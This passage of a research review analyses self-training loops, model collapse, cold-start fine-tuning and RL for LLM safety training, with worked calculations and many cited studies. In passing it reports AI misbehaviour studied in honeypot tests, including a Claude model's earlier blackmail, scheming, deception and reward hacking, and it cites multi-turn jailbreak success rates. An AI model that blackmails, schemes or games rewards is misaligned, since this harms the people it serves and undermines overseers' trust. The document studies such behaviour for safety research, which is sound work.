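On easy tasks, the second-round gain was too small to distinguish from zero, and one run got worse. On hard tasks, where the model had more room for gains, all four runs kept improving, though more slowly. With 64 attempts per task (pass@64), the starting model still scored higher than the trained model in all four runs, on both sets of tasks. In one run on the easy tasks, the trained model led by 53.0% to 46.0% at pass@8 but trailed by 61.5% to 68.0% at pass@64.

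That would be a poor outcome in a search for new proofs, but it may be what a developer wants for refusals. A user usually sees one answer, but an attacker can keep trying until a harmful one appears. If 1% of a model's answers to some request are harmful, 64 attempts have a 47% chance of producing at least one. Concentrating probability on acceptable answers reduces this risk, but it also leaves the next round with less variety to select from. It doesn't settle whether such a loop can go beyond the model's starting coverage.

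Measurement noise can also look like progress. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B twice on difficult mathematics problems without training it in between. Using a common definition of new ability, they counted a problem as newly learned if the model had no correct answers in 128 samples at first and at least one later. The unchanged model appeared to have learned 7 of the 25 problems it had initially missed, or 28%. Each of the seven had only one correct sample. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time will fail all 128 attempts more than half the time, so gains like these are unsurprising.

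Xu and colleagues pooled 11 evaluations of the untrained model, a total of 1,408 attempts per problem, and tested each problem for a change larger than chance would explain. The test found no improvement when they applied it to the untrained model. They then looked at 22 problems that the model had solved at most five times in those 1,408 attempts. Three rounds of training on a stronger model's solutions improved results on 8 to 11 of them, while three kinds of self-training improved results on zero to two. For the ten problems the model had never solved, the difference was too small to be conclusive.

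Average accuracy can also rise while the model gets worse at some problems. On a larger set of problems near the limit of the model's ability, training on its own correct answers raised accuracy by 5.6 points, yet the model no longer reliably solved 106 of the 1,163 problems, when noise alone would account for about eight. Results also varied between runs. When the model trained on the answers that most of its samples agreed on, its accuracy changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points in three otherwise identical runs.

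Xu and colleagues had the same problem when measuring safety. A test with ten harmful prompts suggested that self-training had reduced refusals by ten points, but the effect disappeared with 50 prompts. Repeating the larger test gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, so it could only rule out changes larger than about 11 points. The rise from 21.88 to 93.56 in *STAR-S* is far too large to be noise, but a difference of a few points between its second and third rounds could be noise. *STAR-S* gives no margins of error.

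### Why a closed loop can't teach the goal

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, offer a general argument about what repetition can achieve. Let X be the goal, such as the correct policy for every request, and let Zₜ be the model after round t. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much knowing the model reduces uncertainty about the goal. If the model writes all its own training data and nothing else influences the selection, then Zₜ₊₁ depends on X only through Zₜ. A basic theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

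I(X;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Zₜ).

Suppose a policy is equally likely to allow or forbid a borderline request, and the model's first inclination matches the policy 75% of the time. That inclination provides about 0.19 of the 1 bit of information needed to determine whether the policy allows the request. Training the model on its own answers can make it follow its inclination every time, but we can't expect this training to make the inclination correct more often.

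An outside signal S, such as a fixed classifier, changes the limit to

I(X;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Zₜ) + I(X;S|Zₜ).

The extra term is the information about the goal that is in the signal but not in the model. If a classifier classifies the borderline request correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the model's, the limit rises from 0.19 to 0.60 bits.

STAR-S has several such signals. People wrote its rules, WildJailbreak supplied the labels for harmful and harmless prompts, and WildGuard checked the answers. The labels also determined when the model received a hint. The argument therefore doesn't rule out gains from STAR-S, but if the developer never changes these sources, the information in the final model can't exceed I(X;Z₀) + I(X;S|Z₀), no matter how many rounds there are. Within that limit, more rounds may still help the model learn from the rules, labels and classifier.

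Even a fully closed loop can improve behaviour, because a model doesn't always use the information it has. It may identify a disguised request as harmful when the prompt restates the rules, but comply when the prompt doesn't. Training can make it refuse in both cases without adding any new information about the policy.

The outside signal also has to stay fixed. Li and colleagues describe a judge that inferred its own grading criteria and then trained repeatedly on its earlier verdicts. Each time, it accepted fewer of the same answers, and it eventually rejected nearly all of them. Each critique looked plausible by itself. A model that grades its own safety answers has the same blind spots when grading as when answering. It could also drift as this judge did, and a developer who read only the latest critiques might not notice.

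### Model collapse and its remedies

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six self-training methods on mathematics for 15 rounds each. With every method, performance improved, levelled off and then declined. In one method, the model wrote its own questions and treated its most common answer to each as correct. The table gives this method's results on 500 test problems.

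| Round | pass@1 | pass@8 | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

The variety of solutions was already falling when accuracy peaked. After the peak, variety and accuracy both fell, so the model was not only narrowing towards its best answers.

A simple statistical model shows how repeating the same process can help and then hurt. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) studies linear regression in which each new fit uses fresh inputs but takes its labels from the previous fit. Every refit removes some of the noise inherited from the original data, along with a little of the real signal. In one case, each fit keeps a fraction s/(s+τ) of the signal and 1/(1+τ) of the inherited noise error, where s measures how strongly the data vary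 in the direction of the signal and τ is the ratio of variables to observations, minus one.

With s = 25 and τ = 1, each fit keeps 96% of the signal but only half of the noise error. If the signal and the original noise both have size 1, their formulas give a total error of 1.07 for the first fit and then 0.69, 0.62, 0.71 and 0.91 for the next four, so two refits are best. A language model is much more complicated, and this loop has no filter, but Step-On-Feet Tuning also found a few useful rounds followed by a decline.

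Keeping earlier data is a well-supported remedy. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) reviews work showing that even a small reserve of real data can stabilise training, and that adding synthetic data to the old data is safer than replacing it. Suppose a model reproduces the mix of answers in its training data exactly, and each round trains it on n of its own samples. Its variety, measured as the chance that two of its answers differ in kind, is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each round. If the developer keeps every earlier batch, including the n original answers, the multiplier in round t is 1 − 1/(n(t+1)²), which quickly approaches 1. With n = 10, the model retains about 35% of its original variety after ten rounds if each batch replaces the last, and about 95% if the developer keeps them all.

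Keeping old safety answers also keeps their mistakes. STAR-S avoids this by keeping only first-round answers to general instructions. It also restarts from the original model each round, so weight changes from fine-tuning don't accumulate across rounds. Errors can still pass from one round to the next through the text the latest model writes. Wu and colleagues didn't compare restarting with continuing from the latest model, so it's unclear how much restarting contributed to their results.

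Fresh prompts help if they reveal faults that earlier rounds missed. In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked the current model with several automated methods at the start of each round and built new training data from the successful attacks. Across four models, the average success rate of X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack they left out of training, fell from 86.0% to 31.5%. Fresh attacks may explain only part of this improvement, because the system also searched for the best training method and data mixture, and could add examples from earlier safety training and general tasks. New prompts alone were not enough in Step-On-Feet Tuning, which never reused a question but whose performance still declined.

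A fixed outside filter can prevent collapse, but its errors then limit how much the model can improve. In a theoretical study of linear regression, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) found that filtering improves the model at first and later pulls it towards the verifier's own estimate. Unless the verifier is perfectly reliable, the early gains level off and may reverse. Further rounds of filtering with a safety classifier such as WildGuard could therefore pull the model towards responses that the classifier wrongly accepts.

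The remaining safeguard is to stop before further rounds make the model worse. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on each round's data and measured how much harder the next round's data was for it to predict. They stopped once the difference had stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds. Stopping then raised average accuracy across the six methods from 39.0% to 46.3%, within one percentage point of the best checkpoint. But new data can differ from the old because it is worse, so a safety pipeline also needs direct tests of harm and over-refusal.

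Zheng and colleagues accept a new model only if it is safer than the last one and still passes checks on over-refusal and instruction following. They set the limits for those checks relative to the original model, so small losses can't build up unnoticed from round to round.

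## Do weak first examples cap the gains from later, harder training?

When further rounds of self-training stop helping, developers often move on to harder training, such as RL on the prompts the model handles worst. This training starts from the model trained on the first examples. If those examples were poor, the later stage could take longer, or it could end with a worse model no matter how long it runs. Slower training only requires more compute, but a lasting limit on performance would be a reason to rebuild the first dataset.

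### Four kinds of weakness

First examples can be too few, too easy, wrong, or right in what the model does but poor in the reasons it gives.

Starting with few examples may do little harm if the model already has the ability they are meant to bring out. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that SFT on only 1,000 examples gave reasoning performance comparable to that of OpenAI's o1-preview. It attributes this to ability already present in the pretrained weights, and argues that pretraining limits what all later training can achieve. A small safety set could work the same way, but if none of its examples shows a harmful request disguised as fiction, the model may still comply with most of those requests when RL begins.

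Examples that are too easy teach the model to refuse what it already refused. The share of its responses to hard prompts that are accepted as training data stays where it was, perhaps at 1%, and the later stage starts from that rate.

Wrong examples, such as a warning followed by the cracking steps, teach the model a behaviour that later training has to undo. RL can undo it if the scorer detects the fault, but not if the scorer misses it, as the judge that accepted the examples did.

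Poor reasoning is harder to notice. A model might refuse the wifi request because the network belongs to someone else, or because the prompt contains the word "password". A scorer that grades only the action gives both refusals the same score, so RL does not directly favour the better one, even though the two reasons will lead to different behaviour on other requests. Kutasov and colleagues saw a large benefit from better reasoning in their honeypot data, but their instruction also changed other things.

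Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, separated reasons from actions more cleanly, though not in safety training. They trained four models to handle airline and retail customers and to shop in a simulated online store. The largest, Gemma 4 31B, reviewed every model's attempts, including its own, and gave an explanation and the correct action for each mistake. Training on the explanations alone beat training on the corrected actions alone for every model on both kinds of task, by 5.0 points on average. An explanation often implies the right action, so the separation isn't complete.

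### A ceiling or a slower start?

Suppose two models begin RL with safety scores of 70 and 40, and every hundred training steps halves the gap between a model's score and its limit. The table shows the model that starts at 70, whose limit is 90, and two possibilities for the model that starts at 40.

| RL steps | Good start, limit 90 | Weak start, limit 90 | Weak start, limit 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
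| 0 | 70.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 100 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 |
| 300 | 87.5 | 83.8 | 75.0 |
| 500 | 89.4 | 88.4 | 78.8 |

In both cases, the model trained on weak first examples is 15 or 20 points behind after 100 RL steps, and a developer who stopped there could easily conclude that those examples had capped its performance. By 500 steps, the gap has almost closed in one case but is still more than ten points in the other. An experiment with a fixed and fairly short RL stage therefore can't show whether weak first examples cap later gains, however large the difference it finds.

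Weak first examples might cap later gains because RL reinforces only what the model produces. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the quality of the supervised model the ceiling for RL, because a model that never succeeds gets the same score for every response and learns nothing. But it also says that RL could take a model from solving 10% of mathematics problems to solving 80%. That describes a threshold the model must reach before RL can improve it, after which it can improve far beyond its starting level.

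### What the starting model has to cover

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, worked out how the cost of self-training depends on coverage. In their theory, the model gets no outside feedback and scores each response by its own log-probability. The "best" response to a prompt x, written y\*(x), is therefore simply the one the starting model p finds most likely. Training should make the model give that response almost every time, on all but a small fraction ε of prompts. They define a coverage coefficient,

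C = the average over prompts of 1/p(y\*(x)|x).

C is the average number of samples needed to get the best response. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only by sampling from the starting model and reading its probabilities needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to C/ε², where ε is the fraction of prompts on which the trained model fails. SFT on the highest-scoring of several samples comes close to this minimum. Halving the failure rate therefore takes about four times as many samples. If the developer samples longer on the prompts that need it, the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/ε, so halving the failure rate only doubles it.

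The formula averages the waits, so a few hard prompts can account for most of the result. The earlier easy, middle and hard groups had acceptance rates of 90%, 20% and 1%. If we treat all acceptable responses to a prompt as one response, the waits are 1.1, 5 and 100 samples. This gives C = 35.4, with the hard group accounting for 94% of the total. The average acceptance rate is 37%, which suggests a wait of fewer than three samples. A developer who checks only that average before moving on to harder training could badly underestimate the difficulty.

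RL doesn't automatically remove the need for good coverage. Huang and colleagues analyse a version of DPO trained on pairs from the starting model, and it still has this requirement. They remove it only by adding active exploration, which rewards the model for trying responses it would otherwise neglect. Success then depends on how much the model can learn about other responses from each one it tries. Suppose a response consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, and each choice adds a fixed amount to the score. There are about a million possible responses, so a model choosing at random would hardly ever find the best one. But it could learn what each choice is worth from a modest number of well-chosen responses, then put together the best response without having seen it.

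For a class of models with this kind of additive structure, Huang and colleagues prove that exploration can need exponentially fewer samples than SFT. The proof also assumes that there is a clear gap between the best response and the runner-up, and that the exploration algorithm can look up the probability of any response. The RL methods used so far in safety training mostly sample from the current model without an exploration bonus, so the theorem shows that training can overcome weak first examples but doesn't establish that ordinary RL will.

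The most likely response is also a poor stand-in for a safe one. In the first wifi example, the model gives cracking instructions half the time. If we treat those as one response, C is only 2 for that prompt, which means excellent coverage of an unsafe response. The most likely response is a better stand-in for a correct one on reasoning tasks. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5-Mini on the most likely of 50 samples, its accuracy rose by 19% on a set of hard mathematics problems and by 2% on an easier set, relative to always choosing the most likely next token. Safety training needs an outside filter to identify good responses. The exact bound then no longer applies, but a developer still can't select a response that never appears in the samples.

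### Groups of sixteen

Ordinary RL runs into the same problem one group at a time. Suppose the model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and a safe response scores 1 and any other scores 0. If a safe response has probability p, the chance that a group contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

| Probability of a safe response | Groups with at least one | Average groups until the first |
|---|---|---|
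| 0.001 | 1.6% | 63 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 1.2 |

Groups without a safe response provide no training signal because all their scores are equal. If one response in a group of 16 is safe, the average score is 0.0625, which puts the safe response 0.94 above average and each unsafe one 0.06 below. GRPO usually divides these differences by the standard deviation of the scores, so the rare safe response gets a large weight of about +3.9, while each unsafe one gets about −0.26.

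At a success probability of 0.001, a pass through 1,000 prompts yields about 16 useful groups. If learning from those raises the probability to 0.01 on the other prompts too, the next pass yields about 149, and at 0.1 a pass yields 815. Training then looks stuck for a long time before it speeds up. If the 16 successes teach the model nothing about the other prompts, training may stay stuck for the whole run.

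Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, calculate how long the wait is. In their simplified model, the probability p of the right answer grows at a rate proportional to p² under RL, but proportional to p under supervised training on that answer. If both constants are 1, the time to get from p₀ to one half is

1/p₀ − 2 for RL, and ln(1/(2p₀)) for supervised training.

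From a starting probability of 0.1, the two times are 8 units and 1.6. From 0.001, they are 998 and 6.2. This difference explains why developers usually put a short supervised stage before RL. Both formulas give a finite time for any starting probability above zero, so a low one delays the gains but doesn't cap them.

In practice, a long enough delay in learning caps the gains from training. Lin and Ie tested models on three question-answering datasets without giving them instructions that explained the task. For Qwen3-0.6B, the estimated probability of the right answer was at most one in a hundred million for every prompt in the first batch, and GRPO failed to get started. A training objective partway between RL and supervised learning did get started, because it makes much larger updates for answers that have a low probability under the model. At a probability of one in a billion, its update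 is about 5.6 million times as large as the RL update. The method requires the text of the right answer, so it suits a financial question better than the wifi request, where thousands of different refusals would be acceptable.

Supervised training learns wrong answers as quickly as right ones, so its speed is a disadvantage when the first examples are wrong. When Lin and Ie corrupted 20% of the labels in the financial dataset, fully supervised training lost 6 to 7 points, while their intermediate objective lost less than one. In their analysis, switching to RL stops the model from learning further errors, but this doesn't mean that RL removes the errors it has already learned.

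### How a penalty can create a ceiling

The KL penalty that RL pipelines often subtract from the score can turn a slow start into a real limit. Suppose again that safe responses score 1 and others 0, and that the penalty is β times the KL divergence from the model that entered RL. Huang and colleagues give the general solution to this kind of problem: the best possible model multiplies each response's original probability by e raised to the power score/β, and then rescales. A safe-response rate of p therefore can't rise above

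p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 0.2, starting rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10% limit the final rate to 13%, 60% and 94%. More training can't raise these limits, because any further gain in score would be smaller than the added penalty. With β = 0.05, all three limits are above 99.9%. Two of the cold-start studies below used penalty coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01, at which this effect is negligible. A developer who uses a strong penalty can weaken it, or update the reference model between stages as Kumar and colleagues did.

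### Four versions of Claude

The closest safety evidence comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who prepared four versions of a Haiku-class Claude model and then trained each with RL.

| Version | Trained on documents about the constitution | Supervised conversations before RL |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | Generic, mostly ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding |
| Documents only | Yes | The same generic data |
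| Documents and harmlessness | Yes | High-quality data focused on harmlessness |
| Documents and values | Yes | High-quality answers about the model's values and beliefs |

For the RL stage, Kutasov and colleagues used environments aimed at harmlessness, since these were the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. During training, they gave every version honeypot tests, questions about the constitution and a broad automated audit. The versions trained on better documents and conversations kept their advantage and were still better at the end of RL. The baseline also improved with more of this training, which they take as a sign that the RL environments had not caused Claude's earlier blackmail.

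The experiment is good evidence that early improvements can persist. In the anti-scheming work with o3 and o4-mini, by contrast, later training for other abilities undid some of the gains. But RL in this experiment pushed in the same direction as the early data, so a long stage of RL on coding tasks would be a harder test.

The baseline's lag after RL doesn't prove that a weak start imposes a ceiling. A model with a slower start and a model with a lower limit would both trail after a fixed amount of RL, and the baseline was still capable of improving. The early data also differed in more than quality. Three versions received an extra stage of training on documents, while the baseline's conversations contained only a little safety data, so its first examples were scarce rather than bad. Kutasov and colleagues say that the early training interacted positively with RL. This could mean that a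 better start raises the limit, or that the better-prepared models learned faster because they produced more good responses for RL to reinforce.

RL improved the models' recall of the constitution but not their scores on open-ended questions about alignment, and Kutasov and colleagues don't know why. This makes a plateau harder to identify, because a model can apparently stop improving on one measure while it continues to improve on another.

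Anthropic similarly describes its midtraining method as an early stage that improves how models generalise from later alignment training. This supports the view that first examples matter, but again does not show whether enough later training could make up for their absence.

### Cold starts in search, service and image tasks

Outside safety, several studies have compared RL with and without a cold start, and the results differ a great deal.

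In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts before RL (a "cold start") made training steadier but didn't raise the final score. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia and recording facts in a fixed format. The researchers sampled its attempts and fine-tuned it on 600 that reached the right answer in valid format. Its average score fell from 34.9 to 32.3, then rose to 49.5 after RL, compared with 51.2 for a model that went straight to RL. Without the cold start, training sometimes collapsed partway through, with the model writing garbled commands that the software couldn't run. This never happened after the cold start.

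The untrained model already answered about a third of the questions, so RL had plenty of successes to reinforce. The model's formatting, however, was unreliable. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes fixing such problems as the usual purpose of a cold start for research agents, which teaches the model how to call its tools and order its steps and leaves the research skill to RL.

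Zeng and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's examples before RL can raise a model's training score without helping on new tasks. They trained Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, one of their customer-service models, with 300 steps of GRPO from each of three starting points: the original model, a version trained on the stronger model's successful conversations, and a version trained on explanations and corrections of its own mistakes. During RL, the version trained on the stronger model's conversations earned higher rewards than the original model on the training tasks but did no better on held-out tasks. The version trained on its own mistakes finished about 5 points ahead of both on held-out tasks, and it matched the original model's best held-out result after about 60 steps.

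Zeng and colleagues suspect that imitation taught the model patterns specific to the training tasks, and that RL on those same tasks then strengthened them. If so, the head start from imitation would be harmful, but the harm would not show up in the training score. However, they tested only one model, and 300 steps may be too few to show how well each version would eventually perform.

A cold start can also damage abilities that the later stage doesn't train. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, to write short captions. They compared RL alone with RL after a cold start on either a tenth or all of the training data. The last row shows their own method, which uses hints instead of a cold start.

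| Training | Caption score | General image understanding | Follows instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 2,333 | 62% |
| RL only | 0.32 | 2,316 | 63% |
| Cold start on a tenth, then RL | 0.68 | 1,976 | 53% |
| Cold start on everything, then RL | 0.99 | 901 | 30% |
| RL with hints | 0.98 | 2,289 | 65% |

Even the small cold start weakened the model's general abilities, and RL didn't restore them. Yan and colleagues call the damage irreversible, but their RL stage rewarded only good captions, so it didn't directly train those abilities. Mixing general tasks into the RL stage might have repaired some of the damage. In safety training, the equivalent risk is that the first dataset teaches the model to refuse too much, and RL on harmful prompts alone doesn't correct it.

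The cold start did, however, improve the final captions. On chest X-rays, where the model had little prior knowledge, RL alone barely changed the quality of its reports, while RL after a full cold start nearly tripled their overlap with the radiologists' wording.

Two other studies also found that the supervised stage affected the final level. *Vela* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 18,800 examples derived from user behaviour. After identical RL, the fine-tuned model scored 7.7 points higher than the original on both benchmarks. Even after RL, the original model scored lower than the fine-tuned model had before RL. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Llama model learned to write formal descriptions of business processes. With supervised training before RL, its final score for following the notation's rules was 0.262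 higher on a 0-to-1 scale. Its simplicity score was only 0.049 higher, and the version without supervised training already did reasonably well on simplicity.

Coverage explains much of this pattern. The cold start made little difference to the search agent, which often succeeded without it, but it made a large difference where the model rarely produced the required format or knowledge. None of these comparisons shows that the weaker start had reached its limit. *Vela*, for instance, used only about 2,000 RL tasks per benchmark.

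### Students that outgrow their teachers

The best evidence against a strict cap comes from research on weak-to-strong generalisation, which Burns and colleagues at OpenAI began in 2023. They fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strong models could outperform the models that supplied the labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that later studies supported this finding.

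Researchers measure the effect as the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 90% after training on correct labels, the gap is 30 points. A student that reaches 78% after training on the teacher's labels has recovered 18 of those points, or 60% of the gap. Zero means the student equals its teacher, and a negative figure means it does worse.

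*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives results for three question-answering tasks and two weak teachers. The standard method in the table adds a loss term that increases the strong student's confidence in its own answers. The selective method relies less on the weak labels by first predicting which questions the student can already answer.

| Task | GPT-2 as teacher, standard | GPT-2 as teacher, selective | Qwen-1.8B as teacher, standard | Qwen-1.8B as teacher, selective |
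|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 61% | 65% | 59% | 71% |
| BoolQ | −11% | 15% | 33% | 41% |
| CosmosQA | 27% | 35% | 21% | 45% |

A student can outperform its teacher because the teacher's labels only have to point towards an ability the student already has. As with judges, random mistakes in the labels tend to cancel out, but a consistent mistake forms a pattern that a capable student can learn very well.

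These results show that a model can become better than its first examples, but not that the quality of those examples is unimportant. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained on weak labels still fall short of students trained on correct ones, and that the errors become much more damaging when the test questions differ from the training questions. Such differences are nearly always present in safety training, since attackers look for requests that the training missed. The experiments also used only one stage of training on weak labels, so they don't show whether a later stage with a better signal would close the remaining gap.

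### When a limit binds, and what lifts it

Weak first examples are most likely to limit later gains when the model almost never produces a good response, success on other prompts doesn't help, and the scorer rates a near miss no higher than a complete failure. They can also limit gains when the scorer has the same fault that the examples taught, or when later training doesn't cover an ability that the first stage damaged.

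Coverage is rarely so poor for plain refusals. Most chat models can decline a request, and a short instruction makes them do it far more often. Claude Sonnet 4 avoided the unethical option in 78% of honeypot tests before any extra training. If that rate applied to every scenario, 98% of groups of 16 responses would contain both good and bad behaviour, and the model would have plenty to learn from during RL. The more plausible risk is that the model learns the right behaviour for narrow reasons and fails in unfamiliar situations. Coverage is more likely to be a problem for responses that are hard to write, such as one that gives a chemistry student everything useful and leaves out only the dangerous detail.

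Hints can help when coverage is the problem. Yan and colleagues began RL by giving the model almost all of the correct answer and asking it to write the rest. They gave it less of the answer as training went on, until it had to write everything itself. On the chest X-rays, this came within about 1% of the result from a full cold start. A safety trainer could supply the opening of a good refusal in the same way, but the model must eventually practise without it because users won't supply one.

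Hints work best when they contain information the model lacks. In the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, the reviewer could see the correct actions and the grading criteria. Removing this information lowered the trained models' success by 7.5 points on average. With it, Gemma 4 31B improved even when it learned from its own reviews of its mistakes, rising from 65.1% to 69.4% on customer service and from 53.1% to 61.0% on shopping.

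Examples from another model can raise the starting rate directly, but the chest X-ray and customer-service results suggest that they may also overwrite other abilities or teach habits that don't transfer. A developer can limit both risks by using such examples only for prompts where the model fails even with a hint.

Training on a wider range of prompts helps if what a model learns from one carries over to others. OpenAI used RL to train traits such as truthfulness, risk awareness and corrigibility (accepting correction) in realistic situations. The trained models beat a baseline that used the same amount of compute on over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks that differed from the training data. Training only on health situations also reduced deception and reward hacking elsewhere. With this much transfer, a model may start to succeed on prompts that would have produced nothing useful on their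 own. Training on easier prompts first relies on the same effect.

Partial credit gives RL a training signal before the first full success. The search agents earned points for finding useful facts as well as for correct answers, and without the points for useful facts the final score was 40.5 instead of 51.2. In the wifi example, a developer might give 0.3 to an answer that leaves out the crucial step. If the model writes such an answer 10% of the time and a fully safe one 0.1% of the time, partial credit raises the share of groups with unequal scores from 1.6% to about 82%.

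Partial credit can also create a new limit on the gains. Once the model gives the 0.3 answer nearly every time, the scores in most groups are equal again and learning stops, even though the model still explains most of the break-in. The developer has to withdraw the credit as the model improves. Yan and colleagues did something similar when they gradually raised the passing similarity score from 0.7 to 0.8.

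### How to test for a ceiling

A proper test would vary only the quality of the first stage and then train every version until it stopped improving. *PriFT* (2026) comes close to this in mathematics. It fine-tuned two Qwen models with several supervised methods and then applied the same RL settings to each result. Models trained with standard SFT were weaker before RL than those trained with an alternative called DFT, but they gained more from RL, especially when the test allowed 16 attempts per problem. The paper's own method, also called PriFT, scored highest overall, and on Qwen3-8B it beat the better of the other two by 4.98 points.

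So the score after the first stage may not predict the final score well. This is probably because some supervised methods make the model's answers more accurate but less varied, which gives RL fewer alternatives to reinforce. The result may not apply to weak examples in safety training, because *PriFT* changed the training method rather than the quality of the examples, and it used mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

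A safety version could start from one base model and one set of prompts. The developer would write a good response to each prompt and then make faulty copies of the dataset. One copy would keep only a tenth of the examples, and another would keep only the easy prompts, repeated to keep the dataset the same size. A third would replace some refusals with a warning followed by harmful steps. A fourth would keep every decision but replace the reasons with irrelevant text of the same length. The developer would train several copies of the model on each dataset, because RL results vary from run to run.

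All the models would then go through the same RL stage, with the same hard prompts and a scorer that reliably detects the planted faults. Any KL penalty would have to be very weak or use the same reference model for every model. Otherwise the penalty itself would put a lower ceiling on the models with worse starts, which could be mistaken for an effect of their first examples.

Training would continue until no version had improved by more than chance over a long stretch, such as the last third of the run. The test prompts must be hard enough that even the best model sometimes fails. On easy prompts, every version will level off near a perfect score and any difference between them will vanish, because a model that fails 0.1% of the time has a failure to learn from in only 1.6% of its groups. The test set also has to be large. With 1,000 independent prompts and a failure rate of about 5%, chance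 can produce a two-point difference between equally good models.

If the curves meet, the weak examples only slowed the model down. If they level off at different heights, the developer can give the models with weak starts the original good examples and resume RL. A model that then catches up had lacked good responses for RL to reinforce. If a model doesn't catch up, the first stage probably did damage that neither better examples nor more RL could repair. Repeating the comparison on harmless prompts and unfamiliar honeypots would show whether a model that caught up on refusals also caught up on those.
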